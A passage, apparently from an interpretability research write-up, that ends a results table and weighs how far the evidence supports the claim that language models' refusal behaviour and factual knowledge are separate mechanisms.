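| Qwen2.5-7B, both Qwen3.5 models and MiniCPM4.1 | Untested | Not shown. The answers are slanted, but nobody measured what the models know | A candidate head in Qwen2.5-7B only |
| Gemma 2 2B | Untested for facts | Not shown. Refusals hardly changed | Not shown. The gate affects later heads but not, so far, refusals |

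In the independent variation column, "half supported" always means that withholding changed while knowledge probably stayed the same. Neither paper includes an intervention that removes a model's facts and leaves its refusals in place, so there is no evidence for the other half in any model.

The fourth claim, that knowing and withholding are separate systems, has no support in any of these models. A weaker claim, that post-training can change what a model says without erasing what it knows, is probably true of GLM-Z1 and Qwen3-8B. The best evidence for it comes from changing the language and from steering, not from the ablations in the March study.
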